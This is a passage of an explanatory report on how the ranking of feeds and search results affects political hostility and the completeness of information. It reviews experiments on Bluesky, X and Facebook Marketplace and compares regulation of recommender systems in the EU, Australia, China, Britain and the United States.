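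This is stronger evidence than the Berkeley trial that the content of a feed affects how people feel about opponents, since opposite changes produced opposite effects. It is not evidence about long-term effects, because the final survey came the day after the trial. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 degrees, but the two studies measured different things. The 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found are a change in warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 points are a change in the gap between warmth towards one party and the other.

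The two versions of the study differ on engagement. In the earlier one, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group. Neither that difference nor any difference in time spent was significant. In the published version, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The earlier version also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. If that is right, a platform could reduce hostility without losing much engagement, as long as it kept the same amount of politics.

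Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that, because of concerns about censorship, "we didn't remove anything." In practice, most of the demoted posts disappeared from view. The extension moved a post down by its position times its number of hostile features times ten, so the fifth post in a feed, with four features, would drop 200 places. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day. Some of the posts they missed may have contained facts or arguments as well as hostility, and the trial did not measure whether participants saw a narrower range of facts or arguments.

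### Limiting the most extreme users

On Bluesky, a smaller social network, outsiders can write feeds that users choose to add. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues built three complete rankings this way and tested them with 2,000 Americans over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts for engagement, as the large platforms do, one was chronological, and one was "diversified". The diversified feed gave less space to people who post constantly, demoted posts likely to be toxic and favoured those likely to lead to constructive discussion.

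Before the election, the engagement feed contained about 37% more political content and moral outrage than the chronological one, and afterwards it contained nearly 80% more. Unlike in the 2020 Facebook experiment, the researchers controlled all the rankings, so the increase is better evidence of what ranking by predicted engagement does.

People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile towards the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. These are errors about what other people think, which is a kind of public information. The diversified feed gave people a more accurate idea of what others found inappropriate, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

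This contrasts with the worse experiences in the Berkeley trial, although the two studies measured experience differently. Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement ranking did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. "Diversified" refers to the range of people whose posts appear, so a feed could give less space to its loudest users and still leave out a position that few people hold.

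### What common approval leaves out

There is a reasonable case for bridging. A post that both parties value was probably written with both in mind, and rewarding such posts gives politicians less reason to attack their opponents. X uses a similar principle in Community Notes, where users add context to posts, and Facebook has used bridging as a signal for ranking comments.

A claim can appeal to supporters of both parties and still be false. Both groups might welcome the false report about free television licences that spread on Google Discover, so it could get a 4 from each. An accurate finding that embarrasses one party might get a 5 and a 1, and Diverse Approval would reject it. These ratings were a model's predictions of what typical voters would like, and the researchers did not systematically check them. The trait scores don't measure truth either. A sincere personal story about a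 useless cure may rate highly for compassion, while a justified warning may be mistaken for fearmongering.

Approval from both sides is also a poor guide to completeness. The method scores one post at a time, as ranking by clicks does, so the ten best posts may all cover the same agreeable story. Someone must also decide which sides count. If they choose Republicans and Democrats, an obvious choice in the United States, then a position that neither party likes, such as view C in the five-slot example, has no group whose approval would raise its score.

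Rules meant to keep quality high removed more material. From mid-November, Diverse Approval left out city and state politics because the organisers wanted posts of national interest. Challenging Stereotypes rejected posts that its model rated as strongly partisan or too pessimistic. Those rules may suit a trial about hostility between parties, but a reader who relied on one of these feeds could miss a fight over a local school budget or a bleak but accurate report on public finances.

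One contest entry, from researchers in Australia, was closer to coverage because it was based on search-result diversification (Nickels, 2024, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). It reached the final, but the organisers did not test it. None of the five entries they tested had a rule for covering the main positions in a dispute.

### Variety on Facebook Marketplace

Companies have tested more varied recommendations directly on less contentious material. *PCap* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at Meta on Facebook Marketplace, where people browse second-hand goods. The system had been learning from past clicks and offering similar items, so the engineers limited how many items from one category, such as furniture or phones, could reach the ranking stage.

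The first experiment used broad limits that differed only between buyers and non-buyers. People saw 0.31% more listings than with no limits, but they did not click significantly more of them, contact more sellers or visit more often. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as people seeing more variety but not acting on it. The published results include the number of views but no measure of variety.

In the second experiment, the limits depended on each person's habits. The engineers measured how widely people spread their clicks with Shannon entropy:

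S = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of a person's clicks that goes to each category. Someone who clicks only furniture scores 0. Someone who divides their clicks equally among four categories scores 1.39, and someone who divides them equally among ten scores 2.30. The engineers divided users into six groups by this score. They then tried different limits on live traffic and kept those that produced the most engagement.

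The personalised limits raised views by 0.22%, clicks by 0.23% and visits by 0.17% compared with the broad limits, partly by reducing variety. On later pages of the feed, the diversity score fell by 1.05% for the group with the narrowest habits, rose by 0.25% for the group with the widest, and changed little for the groups in between.

These effects are small, but the method raises a problem for news. A platform that sets variety by each person's clicks will give a broader feed to people who already read widely and a narrower one to those who don't. Claussen and colleagues found a similar pattern on the German news site. The Marketplace limits apply to categories of goods, and similar limits on a news site could mix politics with sport but would not add a missing side of a political dispute.

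In the first experiment, showing people a wider choice brought no extra clicks, but it did not measurably reduce their clicks or visits either. That is encouraging, because a company that wanted variety for its own sake could have kept the broad limits with little apparent loss.

### Letting users choose

Another approach is to let people choose what their feed favours. Bluesky already offers feeds made by outsiders as well as its own. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that shows posts by people in a user's network about research papers. Anyone who picks it can tell what it is for, but it can only be as broad as that network.

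In March 2026, a team at Bluesky introduced Attie, an experimental app that builds a feed from a description in ordinary language, according to heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*. It can also use a person's past activity on Bluesky and related services (The Next Web, 2026). Someone could ask for calm posts from both sides of a debate about nuclear energy, which no setting on an ordinary feed allows. They could also ask for posts by people who share their views, as many users of X in effect did in the simulation by Milli and colleagues.

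*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that existing controls can make people more aware of how a system selects content and make that content less extreme, but that the effects on political diversity vary. It also describes "tunnel vision", in which discussion concentrates on a few aspects of an issue and leaves out the rest. Users can't ask for a missing aspect they have never heard of, though they could ask the software to look for one.

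Several members of the Berkeley team are now building GreenEarth, open-source ranking software meant to let people on Bluesky choose feeds like the ones in the trial. The contest organisers, however, designed the contest around rankings that users don't have to choose, because they expected most people never to use the controls.

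## Laws that regulate how feeds and search results are ranked

Governments have begun to regulate ranking. Some laws require companies to disclose how they rank items. Others require them to offer users a different feed, limit certain harms, or treat ranked websites fairly. None of the EU, British or Australian rules below requires a feed or results page to cover the main parts of a subject or to give rival views a set share of space. China's rules call for more varied recommendations, but they also require platforms to promote values that the state approves.

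### Disclosing the main parameters

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has applied to the largest services since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems. They must state the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters.

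Article 27 does not require platforms to publish numerical ranking weights, so X went beyond it by publishing its own in August 2026. Even full disclosure does not change the list. In the five-slot example, the page could carry an accurate notice that it orders items by their chance of a click, but readers would still not learn that view C exists.

Researchers may gain more from the Act than ordinary readers do. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest services to study the risks those services pose to society. This data could help answer questions that outside audits cannot, such as which posts X's model predicts a given person will reply to. In December 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest services, fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

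### A feed without profiling

Article 38 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts or a list of what is popular with all users can meet this requirement. TikTok announced in 2023 that its non-personalised European feeds would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*.

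A popularity feed can be less balanced than the personalised feed it replaces. In the five-slot example, switching to the popularity feed would raise view A's share of exposure across the whole population from 60% to 100%, and supporters of B and C would no longer see their own views. Article 38 lets people opt out of a feed built from their own past behaviour, but a company can still rank by predicted clicks.

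Meta offered feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps went back to the personalised feed when users closed them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued over this shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. On October 2 a judge at the Amsterdam District Court held that the design interfered with users' freedom to choose. The judge ordered Meta to make the alternative easy to reach and to remember the user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The ruling was preliminary and covered only Dutch users, and Meta said it would appeal.

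The case suggests that campaign groups can use national courts to enforce the Act without waiting for the Commission. The case was about users' control over their feeds, so the judge did not have to decide whether the alternative feed would inform them better.

China has a similar rule. Since March 2022, services there that use recommendation algorithms have had to offer either an option that doesn't rely on personal characteristics or an easy way to turn recommendations off. They must also let users choose or delete the tags used to target them.

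### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia has tried to deal with the problem in the Dutch case by making the user's choice of feed a lasting default. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), released with draft legislation on September 8, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose between a default feed that includes personalised recommendations and one that shows the friends and creators they follow.

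GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts but leaves open how the platform orders them. A company might therefore be able to rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement, although press reports have sometimes described the change as a switch to chronological feeds. Hutchinson (2026), for example, wrote of "chronological defaults" and an opt-in algorithm in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* In the earlier example of two posts on X, the followed-accounts feed would remove the politician's insult because the viewer doesn't follow that politician. But if someone the viewer follows posted the same insult, it could still rank above the article about the budget.

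The exposure draft of the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* gave the communications minister power to require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content a service recommends. It did not itself prescribe the two feeds. *Digital duty of care*, a commentary on the draft by the law firm Mallesons, discusses the minister's power under the heading "My feed, my way - or the Minister's way".

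The draft defined a "recommender feature" as one that selects material using any information the service has associated with a user's account. Read literally, this definition covers even a chronological feed, because the list of accounts a person follows is such information. But a rule limited to recommender features would miss the simplest form of ranking by clicks, a results page that orders items by everyone's clicks and ignores the individual account. The draft's wider duty does apply to search engines.

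Parliament amended the bill before passing it on November 25, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that the law takes effect in a year and requires platforms to offer an easy-to-find switch for turning off algorithmic feeds. The government won the votes of the Greens, a smaller party, by agreeing to let individuals and groups sue platforms that breach their duty of care. The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of A$4 billion could be fined up to A$200 million.

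GeekRadar reports that the government is still consulting on rules that will specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 elections (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*).

An Irish bill would go further than either the EU or Australia. According to the *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), video-sharing platforms could use profiling to recommend content to adults only if those adults had opted in and the platform had given them alternatives. The bill would ban recommender algorithms altogether for under-18s and for users whose age the platform doesn't know.

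### Duties to reduce harm

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act come closest to regulating the quality of public information in the EU. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health, freedom of expression and media pluralism. Companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing the ranking. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violations.

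A missing viewpoint could count as such a risk. For example, if a search engine left one of four recognised treatments for a common illness out of its results, someone could argue that this harmed public health. However, the Act does not define healthy civic discourse, set a minimum for subtopic recall or specify how much exposure each side of a dispute should get. Each company first assesses its own risks, and the Commission then decides whether to challenge the assessment.

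The Commission has opened several proceedings that involve recommender design:

- In April 2024 it began investigating Meta, partly over the demotion of political content on Facebook and Instagram. The concern was whether Meta had been open enough about the policy and given users a way to challenge it.
- In December 2024 it opened a case on TikTok's handling of election risks, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. It is examining whether people manipulated TikTok's recommendations through coordinated or automated activity.
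- In January 2026 it widened an existing investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender systems, including the move to a system based on Grok.
- In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design is addictive. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

These cases concern openness, manipulation, risk management and compulsive use. A company could fix its problems in all of these areas and still show people an incomplete account of a subject. The Meta case is also relevant to completeness, because a platform that demotes politics can remove a great deal of public information without favouring either side.

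Australia's duty of care has a narrower purpose. The September draft would require platforms to protect people from "seriously harmful" material, such as child abuse, violent threats and the promotion of terrorism or suicide, with further protections for children. Platforms would also have to assess risks every year, and before any change that could create new ones. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) found little in the draft to suggest that the duty would in practice cover risks to democracy, elections or media freedom, which are central to the EU's law.

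China has tried more directly to make feeds varied. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies ran a campaign against abuses of algorithms. One target was the "information cocoon", a feed that keeps giving people more of what they already like. The agencies told platforms to make recommendations more diverse and to stop pushing highly similar content.

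The campaign sought variety within political limits. China's 2022 rules also require services to uphold "mainstream values" and to give prominent placement to material that reflects them, such as on home screens and in lists of popular searches. A platform could meet both demands by mixing football, cooking and science with political news from a single point of view.

### Fair treatment for the sites being ranked

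Competition law protects businesses that depend on a search engine for visitors. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on the company's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to rank businesses fairly, be open about how it does so, and provide an effective way to raise complaints. The proposal covers AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as ordinary results.

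Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services above similar ones from rivals, and requires them to apply fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. In March 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Google's search results favoured its own services, such as those for shopping and travel.

These rules could sometimes help readers. If Google demoted a small medical publisher by mistake, a complaints process might restore its pages, and with them information about a treatment that no other page on the list mentioned. But a ranking can apply the same rule to every publisher and still be one-sided. In the five-slot example, the page about C ranked below more popular pages under such a rule, so its publisher may have no grounds for complaint. The US order for Google to share data with rivals also sets no standard for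 the results.

### Will people use the alternatives?

One objection to user choice is that most people keep the default settings, as many seem to do with the preset search engine in Microsoft's browser. Pearlman (2026) reported in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred personalised feeds to be off by default.

Making the choice visible may help. About a quarter of the people who finished the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were already using the chronological feed. The participants were active users, so the share among all users may be lower, but the figure suggests that a sizeable minority will use an alternative that is easy to find. Australia's notification goes further by asking everyone to decide. The government's September announcement did not settle which feed people will get if they ignore the notification,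 and for many users that default could matter more than having a choice.

Turning personalisation off by default would reach many more people, but it would also affect people who like their recommendations. A new user who follows nobody would have an empty feed unless the company filled it with popular posts. Australian campaigners for an opt-in rule proposed that separate discovery feeds show broadly popular material instead of personal recommendations. That would reduce profiling but could make minority views even harder to find, for the same reason that TikTok's popularity feed could.

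Another objection is that chronological order, the main alternative, also has faults. Compared with the default rankings, chronological feeds contained more material from untrustworthy sources on Facebook, but more posts from news organisations on X. A law that required every platform to use chronological order would therefore help on some measures and do harm on others. Article 38 avoids this by letting each company design its own alternative, but this also allows a company to offer a poor one.

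Platforms also argue that people don't want the alternatives. Hutchinson says Meta and others have repeatedly claimed that users say they prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less when they get them. But engagement is the measure in dispute, because people who spend less time on a feed may be better off. Hutchinson suggests that less scrolling could be good for society even though it costs platforms revenue. People will be better informed, though, only if they spend some of the time they save on a better source.

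### Who would decide what is balanced?

The free-speech objection is stronger against some rules than others. In Australia, the opposition attacked the whole law. McGuirk quotes Taylor calling it "a blank check for political censorship", and the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* said that protecting children must not become an excuse to give politicians power over lawful speech, news and political debate. The US government objected in particular to the possible design rules, raising concern about "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems" (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*).

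The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, answered that Australians would now decide what they see, "rather than someone in the United States deciding". This is a good reply, at least for the choice of feed, because a rule that lets people see posts from accounts they picked favours no opinion, and anyone who likes the recommendations can keep them.

The September draft of the law let the minister add new kinds of material to the list of serious harms if satisfied that they "may cause serious harm". A future government could try to use this power against lawful speech it disliked. Companies that face very large fines may also remove or demote borderline posts to be safe, even if no minister asks them to.

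The EU's law raises a similar concern, because "civic discourse" is a vague term and a regulator could cite it to press a platform to demote opinions. The Act provides some protection by requiring companies to also assess risks to freedom of expression and media pluralism, and to consider fundamental rights when they choose their remedies. A platform that suppressed lawful political views to protect civic discourse could therefore create another risk that it would have to address.

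A legal duty of balance would go much further, since officials or judges would have to decide which positions count and how much space each deserves. The United States once imposed such a duty on broadcasters. The fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 1949, required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and give opposing views a reasonable hearing. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969, mainly because there were too few radio frequencies for everyone who wanted one. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987, arguing that it had led stations to avoid controversial subjects so they would not have to air replies.

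A platform that had to balance every political dispute it showed might react in the same way. The easiest way to comply could be to show less politics, as Facebook did for other reasons after 2021. Supporters of such a duty can reply that a few companies now control access to a lot of public information, much as a few broadcast stations once did. The analogy is imperfect because nobody needs a scarce frequency to start a website, though it is hard to reach many people without a large search engine or feed.

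US courts are unlikely to uphold a general requirement that platforms present balanced views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis and did not rule on every part of either law.

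The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that rank content only by users' behaviour, without applying the platform's own standards. A company may have a weaker claim that such a feed is its speech than if the feed demoted misinformation or promoted authoritative sources. A platform could strengthen its legal protection by adding editorial judgements to a ranking based on clicks.

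Limits on personalisation may be easier to defend than a duty of balance, since they don't require the state to favour particular views. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. The court was considering a challenge to the whole law, and left individual platforms free to argue that their own feeds are protected speech.
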